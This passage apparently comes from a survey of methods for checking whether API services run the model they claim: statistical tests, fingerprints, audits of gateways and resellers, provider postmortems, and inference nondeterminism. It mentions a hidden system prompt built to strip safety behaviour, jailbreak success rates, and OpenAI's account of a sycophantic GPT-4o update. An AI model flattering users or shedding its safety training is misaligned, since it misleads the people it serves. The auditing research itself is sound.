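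The verifier scores each answer by how improbable its tokens are under the reference model. For each token, the verifier ranks the model's whole vocabulary from most to least probable and records the token's rank. The score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks. A three-token answer whose tokens rank 1st, 1st and 3rd has a score of (0 + 0 + 1.10)/3 ≈ 0.37. An answer whose tokens all rank 1st has a score of zero.

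Now suppose that the verifier generates nine answers to the same prompt with the reference model and scores them too. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is simply a tenth draw from the same source. It is equally likely to be the least surprising of the ten, the most surprising, or anything in between. If six of the nine reference answers have lower scores and three have higher ones, the rank of the service's answer is 6/9 ≈ 0.67. (When scores tie, a random number decides the order.)

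One rank reveals nothing, but over 100 different prompts the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a quantized model picks slightly less probable tokens, too many ranks will be close to 1. If the provider uses a lower temperature, too many will be close to 0. To measure the unevenness, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which sorts the *n* ranks and compares each with the place it would have in a perfectly even spread:

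*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²

For four prompts, the ideal ranks are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a statistic of 0.02, while ranks of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38. Even the lopsided second set does not reach the 5% threshold with so few prompts, so the experiments used 100 prompts, with 100 reference answers to each.

Zhu and colleagues also considered a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper copy. They varied that share from zero to 100% and averaged the test's power over the range. A test that detected nothing would average about 0.05, its false-alarm rate, and a perfect test would average nearly 1.

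| Quantized copy | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test does better than the MMD test on all three 4-bit copies, though only slightly for Llama. The comparison may be a little unfair to the MMD test, which used 100 answers from the service instead of the 250 that Gao and colleagues used. Neither test detects 8-bit quantization reliably with this number of queries, and for Gemma the results are no better than chance.

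The tests detected other changes more easily. When Zhu and colleagues added a hidden system prompt designed to remove a model's safety behaviour, the rank test averaged at least 0.858 and the MMD test at least 0.753. This is encouraging for safety evaluations, because a system prompt that undoes safety training matters much more than a rounding difference. Both tests could also detect retraining on 500 examples.

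Legitimate differences in hardware caused some false alarms. Zhu and colleagues ran the same weights on two types of Nvidia chip and tested one against the other. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the rank test rejected the match in 6 to 9% of trials, depending on the model, and the MMD test in 8 to 14%. The MMD test also rejected Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial, while the rank test rejected it in 19%. The service had been dropping the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

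### Fingerprints

The tests described so far check whether a service matches one named model. A fingerprint can also show which model on a list of candidates is the most likely match.

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few models identified themselves correctly, and those that did usually gave only their family, such as Llama or Phi. Several gave the name of a competitor's model, probably because their developers had trained them on its output. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, identified itself as GPT-3. A provider can also use the system prompt to instruct a model to give any name.

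Even wrong answers can be distinctive, and LLMmap uses them to identify models. Its eight queries include questions about the model's origins, requests that models normally refuse, and text in a mixture of languages. Software converts each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network uses these lists to choose among 42 model versions. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on answers from simulated applications with many different system prompts and sampling settings. It identified the right version more than 95% of the time.

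That figure applies when the model is known to be one of the 42. For other cases, Pasquini and colleagues built a second version that computes a signature from the answers and looks for the nearest one in a database. Adding a new model to the database requires collecting its signature but not retraining the network.

LLMmap comes from computer security, where the aim is to identify the model behind an application, whatever its settings. A verifier often wants to detect changes to those settings, but a fingerprint designed to stay the same under a new system prompt or sampling setting will not reveal them. Ristea and Mavroudis make a related point about this family of methods, which look for a swap of one model for another. A provider may alter something around a model and consider the model itself unchanged, in which case there is no swap to detect.

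*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses a much simpler signal, a model's one-word answers to questions such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100. These answers are far from random. Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 37, 42 and 57. Bruckner asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages, on topics such as numbers, letters, colours, cities and a coin flip. This produced 40 answer distributions per model and cost $34 in total.

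The distance between two models is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their distributions, averaged over the 40. To calculate it, one takes the average *M* of two distributions *A* and *B*, and measures how far each lies from that average:

JSD(*A*, *B*) = ½ Σₓ *A*(*x*) log₂(*A*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)) + ½ Σₓ *B*(*x*) log₂(*B*(*x*)/*M*(*x*))

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two models' answer distributions is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. If one model always says heads and another says heads and tails equally often, the divergence is about 0.31. Two halves of the same model's answers had a median divergence of 0.140, compared with 0.463 for different models.

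A verifier accepts a service's claim if the distance from the reference is below a threshold. With the threshold set so that both error rates were equal, the method rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted the same share of wrong ones. With 16 of the 40 distributions (240 questions), the error rate was 9.5%. An audit of that size costs at most a few cents.

Those rates are for telling apart whole models on the same mixture of hosts, but in practice the reference and the suspect usually run on different hosts. Bruckner found 34 cases in which two providers served the same named model. Their median distance was 0.227, noticeably more than between two halves of one model's answers. In ten of the 34, the distance exceeded that of the closest 5% of different-model pairs. Bruckner describes these ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do, which is too strong, because a typical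 pair of distinct models is 0.463 apart. Some of the ten may be substitutions, and others may just have different serving software. The error calculation also used other companies' models or other versions as the wrong models, so the 7.3% rate doesn't show how well the method detects a quantized copy.

Fingerprints can also reveal relationships between models. Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but its distance from an openly available Qwen model was 0.141, as close as two halves of one model's answers are to each other. Retraining can erase such similarities. An Nvidia model documented as a Llama derivative was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. Overall, a model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

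### Models whose weights are secret

If a model is open, the verifier can download the weights that the developer evaluated and use them as the reference. Reference answers for a closed model can come only from a service, normally the developer's own, and this limits the methods the verifier can use.

| Method | What the verifier needs besides the service's answers | Usable for closed models |
|---|---|---|
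| Model Equality Testing | Stored reference answers, about ten per prompt, at the same settings | Yes, with a trusted service as reference |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Reference weights running locally, with log-probabilities | No |
| LLMmap | A trained classifier and sample answers from the candidates | Yes |
| Single-token fingerprint | Stored one-word answers from a trusted service | Yes, unless the model always reasons first |

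These methods all work without the provider's help or log-probabilities from the service being tested. Checks such as *DiFR* (2025) can compare individual tokens by reusing the random seed behind an answer, but the provider has to supply the seed.

The exception for reasoning models matters more each year. Many leading models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and Bruckner excluded those in which this cannot be turned off, because their final word comes from a different process. He also excluded some flagship chat services that billed for 40 to 60 tokens per one-word answer without showing the other tokens.

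A test that uses a service as the reference cannot confirm which model version that service runs. If a reseller's answers match those from OpenAI's own API, both probably run the same model, but it may not be the version described in OpenAI's system card. An evaluator could partly address this by storing a few hundred answers on the day of the evaluation. Anyone could later test the service against that record, since Gao and colleagues' method works just as well with a service's own earlier answers as the reference.

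Resellers often make testing harder by adding their own system prompts, retrieved documents or sampling settings, which change the answers without changing the model. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for questions whose answers stay the same despite these additions. They ask the reference model for obscure numerical facts and keep the questions to which it repeatedly gives the same answer, whether right or wrong. The method relies on moderately obscure questions, which one model answers consistently and other models answer differently. Every model gets the common facts right, and a model's answers about the most obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next.

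The verifier then repeats the questions to measure how often the reference model disagrees with its own stored answers. GPT-5.4 disagreed on 1.6% of 317 questions. Because that estimate could be low by chance, Fang and colleagues assume an honest service disagrees at the upper end of a 99% confidence bound, about 4%. A service that answered all 317 questions would fail at roughly 20 disagreements, a number an honest service would reach less than 5% of the time.

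In a test of 16 commercial models, this method detected all 155 substitutions that would make economic sense and raised no false alarms in 16 honest trials. Fang and colleagues then tested five of the models with role instructions, retrieved documents and different temperatures. Their method detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 honest trials. Model Equality Testing also detected all 60, but it falsely flagged 29 of the 30 honest trials. LLMmap detected 46 substitutions and falsely flagged 19 honest trials.

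Fang and colleagues designed the winning method and adapted the others for the comparison, so an independent repetition would be useful. Thirty trials without a false alarm are also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. Model Equality Testing worked as designed in the 29 cases, because it tests whether the answers have the same distribution and a new system prompt changes that distribution. A customer worried about receiving a cheaper model would count these cases as false alarms, while a regulator whose safety certificate covers the whole served configuration might count them as detections. Verifiers therefore have to decide which changes matter to them before choosing a test.

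### A provider that does not want to be caught

Most of the experiments above involve a provider that doesn't try to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the main approaches under harder conditions, including quantized models and services that substitute a model only some of the time.

Classifiers that recognize a model's writing style could not tell a quantized copy from the original. Asking the model to identify itself did not reveal its size, version or precision. Benchmark scores barely change under mild quantization, and a provider can treat well-known benchmark questions differently from other traffic. Comparing temperature-zero answers word for word can produce false alarms, because legitimate differences in software and hardware also change the text. The MMD test lost statistical power when only part of the traffic went to another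 model. Log-probabilities gave stronger evidence than text, but many services do not return them.

Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-only method works reliably in every setting against a determined provider, and suggested protected hardware as a possible remedy. Later tests have improved on several of the methods they tried, but their conclusion has held up.

A provider might recognize the test questions. Zhu et al. and Fang et al. reduce this risk by using ordinary-looking prompts that are easy to replace, but neither group claims to have eliminated it. Zhu et al. state that they have not tested their method against a provider who knows exactly how it works, and Fang et al. offer no guarantee if a provider recognizes every question.

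The other reason is arithmetic. If a service sends a fraction *q* of requests to another model *A*, its answers follow the mixture (1 − *q*)*P* + *qA*. The average features of this mixture differ from those of *P* by only *q* times the full difference, and the MMD is a squared distance, so

MMD(*P*, mixture) = *q*² × MMD(*P*, *A*)

When one request in five goes to a different model, the MMD is only 4% of what it would be if every request did. The verifier would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution equally well.

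Fang and colleagues measured how partial substitution affected their own method by simulating it with stored answers. To catch 95% of offending services with two rounds of questions, the method needed the substitute to handle at least 15 to 34% of requests if it was a budget model, and 22 to 55% if it was of the same class as the original. The simulations assumed that the service randomly chose which requests to send to the substitute. If the choice depends on who is asking or what they ask, the verifier's sample may not represent other people's traffic.

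Newer methods catch more kinds of cheating, but some still go unnoticed. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which audits services that resell access to many models, reports that the model and the questions still affect how easily quantization can be detected. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the same problem using the likelihood of a service's answers.

### Reading a pass and a fail

A pass means that the verifier found no difference large enough for the test to detect, on those prompts, from that account and on that day. The strength of this evidence depends on the test's power to detect the change in question. If a test has 95% power against a full swap to a smaller model, a pass is good evidence against that swap, but it is almost no evidence against 8-bit quantization if the test detects that only 5 to 15% of the time. Auditors should therefore report the power alongside the result,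 ideally for a list of specific changes.

A failed test means the answers differ from the reference by more than chance would readily explain. The cause could be a different model, but also a lower temperature, an added system prompt, a new chip or a missing space. An auditor can rule some of these out by repeating the test at several settings or inspecting the answers, and can ask the provider about the rest.

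When substitution is rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct detections. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 services, 50 of which have switched models, using the single-token method with false-positive and false-negative rates of 7.3%. The test will catch about 46 of the 50, but it will also flag about 69 of the 950 services that have not switched, so 60% of the flags will be wrong. Retesting the flagged services with a different method would help if the second method does not make the same mistakes.

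A failed test also doesn't measure how far off a published score is. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between services' answers with the difference in their accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test. The MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Some services with very different answers had nearly the same score, often because both did badly in different ways. A verifier who wants to know whether the score still holds has to run the evaluation again on the service.

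## Audits of commercial services

A researcher who sets up a test service knows which model it runs and can therefore count the test's mistakes. Outsiders don't know which model a commercial service runs, so how strongly a flag counts as evidence against a provider depends on how often the test flags honest ones.

### False alarms on honest providers

*API-TAIL*, an October 2026 paper from researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for detecting services that send only some requests to a cheaper model. The verifier needs the claimed model's weights, but only one answer per prompt from the service.

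The verifier runs each answer through the claimed model to see how surprising its tokens are. A token's surprisal *s* is its log-probability with the sign reversed. The model's probabilities also give the mean *H* and variance *σ*² that the surprisal would have if the model had chosen the token itself. The score of an answer is its total excess surprisal divided by the standard deviation:

*z* = Σₜ (*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σₜ *σ*ₜ²)

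Suppose that at each of 30 positions the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. Its answers contain three of the unlikely tokens on average, and an answer with exactly three scores zero. An answer with eight unlikely tokens scores just above 3, and fewer than 1% of the model's answers would contain eight or more. A score this high suggests that a different model wrote the answer.

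An honest provider can also return surprising answers if it uses a higher temperature than the verifier assumed. But a higher temperature shifts the scores of the whole batch, while a substitute model that handles one request in ten affects only a tenth of the answers. The verifier therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, keeps the one at which the scores add up to nearly zero, and then counts the answers that score above 3. Without this adjustment, the test's power fell to zero in three of four experimental conditions.

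Providers also choose default system prompts, repetition penalties and cutoffs that exclude improbable tokens, usually without documenting them. A statistical test rejects its null hypothesis if the data fit it badly. If that hypothesis is that the claimed model ran with one particular group of settings, it is false for many honest providers. TokenRhythm instead used a composite null hypothesis, which holds if any of 16 to 19 legitimate setups could have produced the answers. It simulated honest audits under each setup, found the number of odd answers that only 5% of audits exceeded, and took the highest such number as the threshold, which was between 5 and 8 out of 200 answers. Without the setups that included repetition penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers.

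The researchers audited 26 endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They collected 143,955 answers for about $30 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, and from providers of possible substitutes. They treated an endpoint as honest if it claimed 16-bit or 8-bit precision or didn't state its precision, documented no added system prompt, and followed the requested temperature. In simulated audits of 200 requests, no endpoint's false-alarm rate exceeded 6.9%.

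To measure power, they replaced 10% of the claimed model's answers with a substitute's. The test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. All six Gemma combinations reached 89% or more. The three weak results were for Qwen:

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Power, answers of up to 30 tokens | Power, answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
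| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sibling of another design | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |

The researchers generated the claimed model's share of these mixtures on their own computers, so the figures do not show that the test would catch substitution by a real provider. The 26 endpoints are also only assumed to serve the models they claim. Honest providers would produce a low flag rate, but so would a dishonest provider whose substitute the test misses.

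The 6.9% ceiling also excludes endpoints with known peculiarities. One Qwen host documents that it adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged that endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. An auditor who took those flags as proof of model substitution would have wrongly accused the host.

Earlier findings that endpoints "differ" therefore need a narrower reading. In the audit of 31 Llama endpoints, Gao and colleagues allowed for two levels of precision but not for undocumented penalties or prompts. The eleven failures are still evidence that the served configurations differed from the reference, but it is unknown how many involved another model. Allowing for more legitimate variation can also make tests less sensitive. In the TokenRhythm study, adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests were calibrated on the same range of setups, and neither detected any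 of the 10% substitutions tried. The TokenRhythm test itself treats 4-bit weights as legitimate and almost never flagged the three 4-bit Qwen hosts, so a customer who wants to know about quantization would need a different test.

### Gateways that route requests

Gateways such as OpenRouter let a customer reach many companies' models through one account. The customer names a model, and the gateway chooses the server that answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* presents IRIS, an audit that asks for coin flips, random numbers or short random strings. Like Bruckner's one-word questions, it relies on the distinctive biases that models show when asked for random output. A classifier trained on known models picks out "tells", which are answers that the claimed model would seldom give.

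The tells also allow an estimate of how many requests went to another model. Let *f* be the share of tells among the service's answers, *a* their share when the claimed model answers, and *b* their share when the substitute does. The estimated fraction of substituted requests is

(*f* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

If those shares are 20%, 2% and 62%, the substitute handled about 30% of requests.

Checking for answers that give away a substitute model ("tells") can detect rare substitution with fewer requests than the MMD, whose signal shrinks with the square of the substituted share. If a substitute handles 10% of requests and 60% of its answers are tells, 50 requests have a 95% chance of producing at least one. A single tell is convincing only if the claimed model almost never produces them, which in this example means no more than about once in a thousand answers.

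The IRIS paper tests the method on 17 models available through OpenRouter, simulating a dishonest gateway by mixing one model's real answers into another's. With 30% substitution and 80 requests, the average power was 85% and the false-alarm rate was 1.7%. That average covers 218 of 272 model pairs and excludes the other 54 as too hard to separate. The excluded pairs include models from the same family, which would be natural substitutes for each other.

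The researchers also compared real hosts of a single open model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to quantization and low-level software. A difference between two hosts does not show which one departed from the developer's version, or whether either gives worse answers. The result is compatible with the low flag rates in *API-TAIL*, because two hosts can differ detectably while both stay within the range of honest setups.

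*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) audited ten commercial gateways without naming them. The researchers put 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography to the official services of 24 models. Each answer had to list its reasoning steps in a fixed format. The researchers trained classifiers on features such as correctness and the number and length of the steps, then asked each gateway the same questions five times per model.

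The classifiers attributed 97% of the official GPT-5 answers to GPT-5. At the nine gateways that offered the model, the share ranged from 13% to 97%, with three gateways below 50%. The gateway with 13% also had low shares for GPT-4o (47%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (63%). Two gateways charged more for GPT-4o than their own published prices and token counts implied, one by 7.6% and the other by 62.8%. These billing gaps are easier to interpret than the classifier results because calculating them takes only arithmetic on the gateway's own figures.

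A low share could mean another model, but an added system prompt or a lower limit on answer length would also change the features. Lin and colleagues tested their classifiers only on official services, not on honest gateways with altered settings, so the false-alarm rate on gateways is unknown. They also treat a change in OpenAI's system_fingerprint code as a sign of model switching, although Ristea and Mavroudis later collected dozens of different codes for individual model names from OpenAI itself.

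On the mathematics questions, the slowest GPT-4o answer took between 45 and 46 times as long as the fastest, both at the official service and at each of the ten gateways. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so the timing results should carry little weight until someone explains the similarity. The researchers use timing only as supporting evidence and leave the causes of all these differences open.

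### Unofficial resellers

Some researchers cannot buy access to leading models directly, because the price is too high or the developer does not sell in their country. They use resellers that do not document where their answers come from. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such resellers in the code of 187 academic papers, of which 116 had been accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Among 92 projects that called hosted models, all from two 2024 conferences, 21 used at least one reseller.

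An audit between September and December 2025 covered eight models at each of three popular resellers, 24 endpoints in all. LLMmap matched 11 endpoints (46%) to a model other than the one advertised, and matched three more only loosely to the right model. To estimate the error rates, the auditors built six services, three of them honest. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. Model Equality Testing had a similar false-alarm rate, 4.7%, but missed 19% of substitutions.

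A 3% false-alarm rate would produce about one wrong flag among 24 honest endpoints, so chance does not explain eleven flags. But a reseller may use settings that the test services did not have, and such settings caused many of LLMmap's false alarms in Fang and colleagues' experiment.

The evidence that the resellers' services differed from the official ones is stronger than the evidence about what the resellers ran, because several of the matches are puzzling. Four of the eleven point to a newer or larger model than the customer ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which would save the reseller nothing. In two others, DeepSeek's reasoning service resembled its non-reasoning one, which could be a changed setting. GPT-5 at two resellers resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet its accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics test was only 2 to 8 points below that of the official service.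 A model that small could hardly do so well. A poor match may mean only that the true source is missing from LLMmap's database.

Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, but its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37%, compared with 84% at the official service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers had reduced or disabled the model's reasoning to save money. But the three results were within a percentage point of each other, which would be unlikely if each reseller had made that change independently. A shared supplier or a common fault in handling the requests could also explain the low scores.

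Safety scores also changed. On one set of harmful requests, the official Gemini service scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers about 0.67 to 0.68. A researcher who used a reseller would have reported the model as safer than it was. The audit does not establish that the 187 papers contain wrong results, since nobody reran their experiments. It also covers only three of the 17 resellers. Four of the 17 have since closed, so some of the original experiments can no longer be repeated through the same service.

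### Changes that providers later explained

Providers sometimes publish the cause of a change that users had noticed, as OpenAI did after its GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT that week could therefore have reached the previous version, the updated version, or the updated version with the changed system prompt.

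OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. An outsider who repeated OpenAI's usual evaluations might therefore have found nothing wrong. OpenAI initially attributed the problem to several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which together had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

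In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers because of faults in the serving system. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long inputs.
- On 25 August, a faulty configuration on one type of chip made the models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
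- Also from 25 August, new token-selection code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After a routine load-balancing change by Anthropic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. At 0.8%, about one in five audits of 200 independent requests would include no affected answers. Real requests were not independent, because a user whose request reached a wrong server was likely to return to it, so one auditor's account might have shown many bad answers and another's none. The share also varied by host, and never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock.

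Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the faults. The company had to combine user reports with internal records to tell the bugs apart. It suspected that the compiler bug affected Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it there.

A similar episode in spring 2026 involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the company lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March and introduced a caching bug on 26 March. On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction to make answers shorter, which hurt coding quality. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April. The API was unaffected, so an auditor who tested the model through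 the API would have missed the problems that Claude Code users had.

One user, Stella Laurenzo, detected the problem from outside Anthropic. She analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had begun doing less research before editing code. InfoQ (2026) notes that these symptoms closely match Anthropic's later account, although the account does not confirm every claim in her report. Internal testing had missed the problem partly because staff used different builds from the public and because the evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality.

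### A fault in the evaluator's own software

A difference can also arise before a request reaches the provider. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models can estimate children's ages from recordings. At first, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a mean estimate of 36.8 years for children whose mean age was 7.4, and described their voices as mature and adult.

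The cause was the client library, the software on the researchers' computer that packaged the audio for Google's service. Version 0.4.0 applied base64, an encoding that represents data as text, twice to each recording, so the model received an unreadable string. The service returned no error, and the model still gave confident estimates for 70 of 84 clips.

Stewart and colleagues spent months adjusting sample rates and background noise, but these experiments could not reveal the fault because every recording went through the same library. They found it by capturing the outgoing data. For one recording of a seven-year-old, the library's old version sent 472,080 characters and version 2.0.0 sent 354,060, a ratio of exactly four to three. The estimated age fell from 48 to 7. Only the library had changed, so this comparison identifies the cause far more firmly than comparing two unknown services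 could.

In May 2026, while the researchers in the same study were still collecting data, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o Audio Preview with a model called gpt-audio. The new model refused all 924 questions about whether a speaker was over 13 and all 924 about whether a speaker was over 18. When it responded to the open question about age, it asked for the clip it should already have received. The researchers could not rule out a second transmission fault, so although they knew the endpoint had changed, they could not tell why its answers had.

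They advise evaluators to check that the transmitted data decode to the intended recording, and to publish library versions, endpoint names and test dates. With those details, a later researcher can at least rule out differences in evaluation software before suspecting the provider.

### From a difference to a cause

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of drift, had a similar problem of interpretation. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, which many readers could take as a loss of mathematical ability.

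The details suggest that at least part of the decline had another cause. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite, which alone gives a score of about 50%. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. When Chen and colleagues left that instruction out, the score fell much less, from 59.6% to 51.0%. Although they knew exactly which two versions they were comparing, they could only partly explain the change.

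Auditors of gateways and resellers usually know less, because they cannot confirm which version produced either of the results they compare. To trace a difference to a cause inside the service, they need evidence from the provider about what it ran.

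## Re-running the computation exactly

If a provider hands over its weights and a log of what it ran, a verifier can repeat the computation and compare the results. If the two runs agree in every bit, the verifier needs no statistics to interpret the comparison. But the same weights and prompt often produce different answers, even at a temperature of zero. Until the verifier knows what causes those differences, it can't tell whether a mismatch comes from ordinary rounding or from a different model.

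### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Models do their arithmetic in floating point, a number format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, the 32-bit version, keeps about seven. Around 100 million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. This matters because most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, where each number in the result is the sum of many products, often thousands. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, can speed this up by dividing a long sum among their cores. Suppose the numbers are 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1. Adding them from left to right gives 1. If one core adds the first pair and another adds the second pair,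 the total is 0. If one core adds the two large numbers and another adds the two ones, the total is 2, which is correct.

The errors in a real model are much smaller, and they change its text mainly when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and then again on a busy server. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, but once one token differed, the rest of the answer usually diverged.

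Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, argues that the unpredictable timing of GPU cores is not the main reason a GPU adds the same numbers in a different order on a second run. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time. Core timing is a common explanation, and Yuan and colleagues, who measured numerical variation across batch sizes, GPU types and multi-GPU setups in 2025, described the cause in roughly these terms.

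A server processes requests together in groups called batches, which vary in size. The number of requests in a batch affects the size of the matrices, and the software uses that size to choose its kernels (GPU programs that each perform one operation) and how they divide up sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

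Batch size is one of several conditions that can change the order of additions. Chip designs differ in how they group additions, and a new version of a kernel library may divide the work differently. A server may also read a long prompt in pieces or reuse stored intermediate results from an earlier request.

These differences are deterministic, because the same conditions give the same bits. Atomic additions are truly random, because many cores add to one shared total in whatever order they finish. That order changes from run to run, and an ordinary log does not record it. A verifier can deal with the other causes by holding the conditions fixed, but has to avoid kernels that use atomic additions on floating-point numbers.

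### How far serving software moves a score

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested whether these effects cancel out over a whole benchmark. They ran five open models through five inference engines (the programs that load a model and generate its answers) and a reference implementation, Hugging Face's transformers library. They used the same weights, prompts, 16-bit precision and type of GPU, set the temperature to zero and processed one request at a time. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest score on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

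| Model | Gap on GSM8K (points) | Gap on GPQA Diamond (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 |

The two large gaps on GSM8K come mostly from default settings rather than rounding, and an evaluator who knows about these defaults can correct them. Ollama, a popular engine for running models on personal computers, added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt, even when set to leave the prompt unchanged. It also penalized repeated words by default, which hurts a model that reasons at length. For the DeepSeek model, removing the token raised Ollama's score by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.67.

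Numerical differences remain after such corrections, and Pape and colleagues found no optimization that consistently raised or lowered scores. On GPQA, one question is worth half a point, so a four-point gap is about eight questions. Rankings were more stable than scores. In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as under the reference implementation, and the exception involved two models with similar scores.

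Repeating a test on one engine does not reveal these gaps. Pape and colleagues ran every configuration with twelve seeds, and on GSM8K and GPQA most engines returned exactly the same score each time. An evaluator could easily mistake that stability for a property of the model. Safety results also differed between engines. For the DeepSeek model, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) varied by 8.9 points.

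Other measurements point the same way. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, compared three models on five frameworks and six benchmarks, and found larger effects on factual tests than on tests of social bias. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), changing only the attention software inside a single engine altered the text for 39 to 55% of prompts. (Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones.)

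Published papers often leave out the information needed to repeat their tests. Pape and colleagues used a language model, with manual checks on a sample, to find 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran models locally. Of the 2,257 that released no code, 36% named the inference engine. Almost a third of the papers with usable code on GitHub did not list the software versions the code needed. A verifier who scores three points below the published score on a small test often cannot rule out a different engine as the reason.

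### Kernels that ignore the batch

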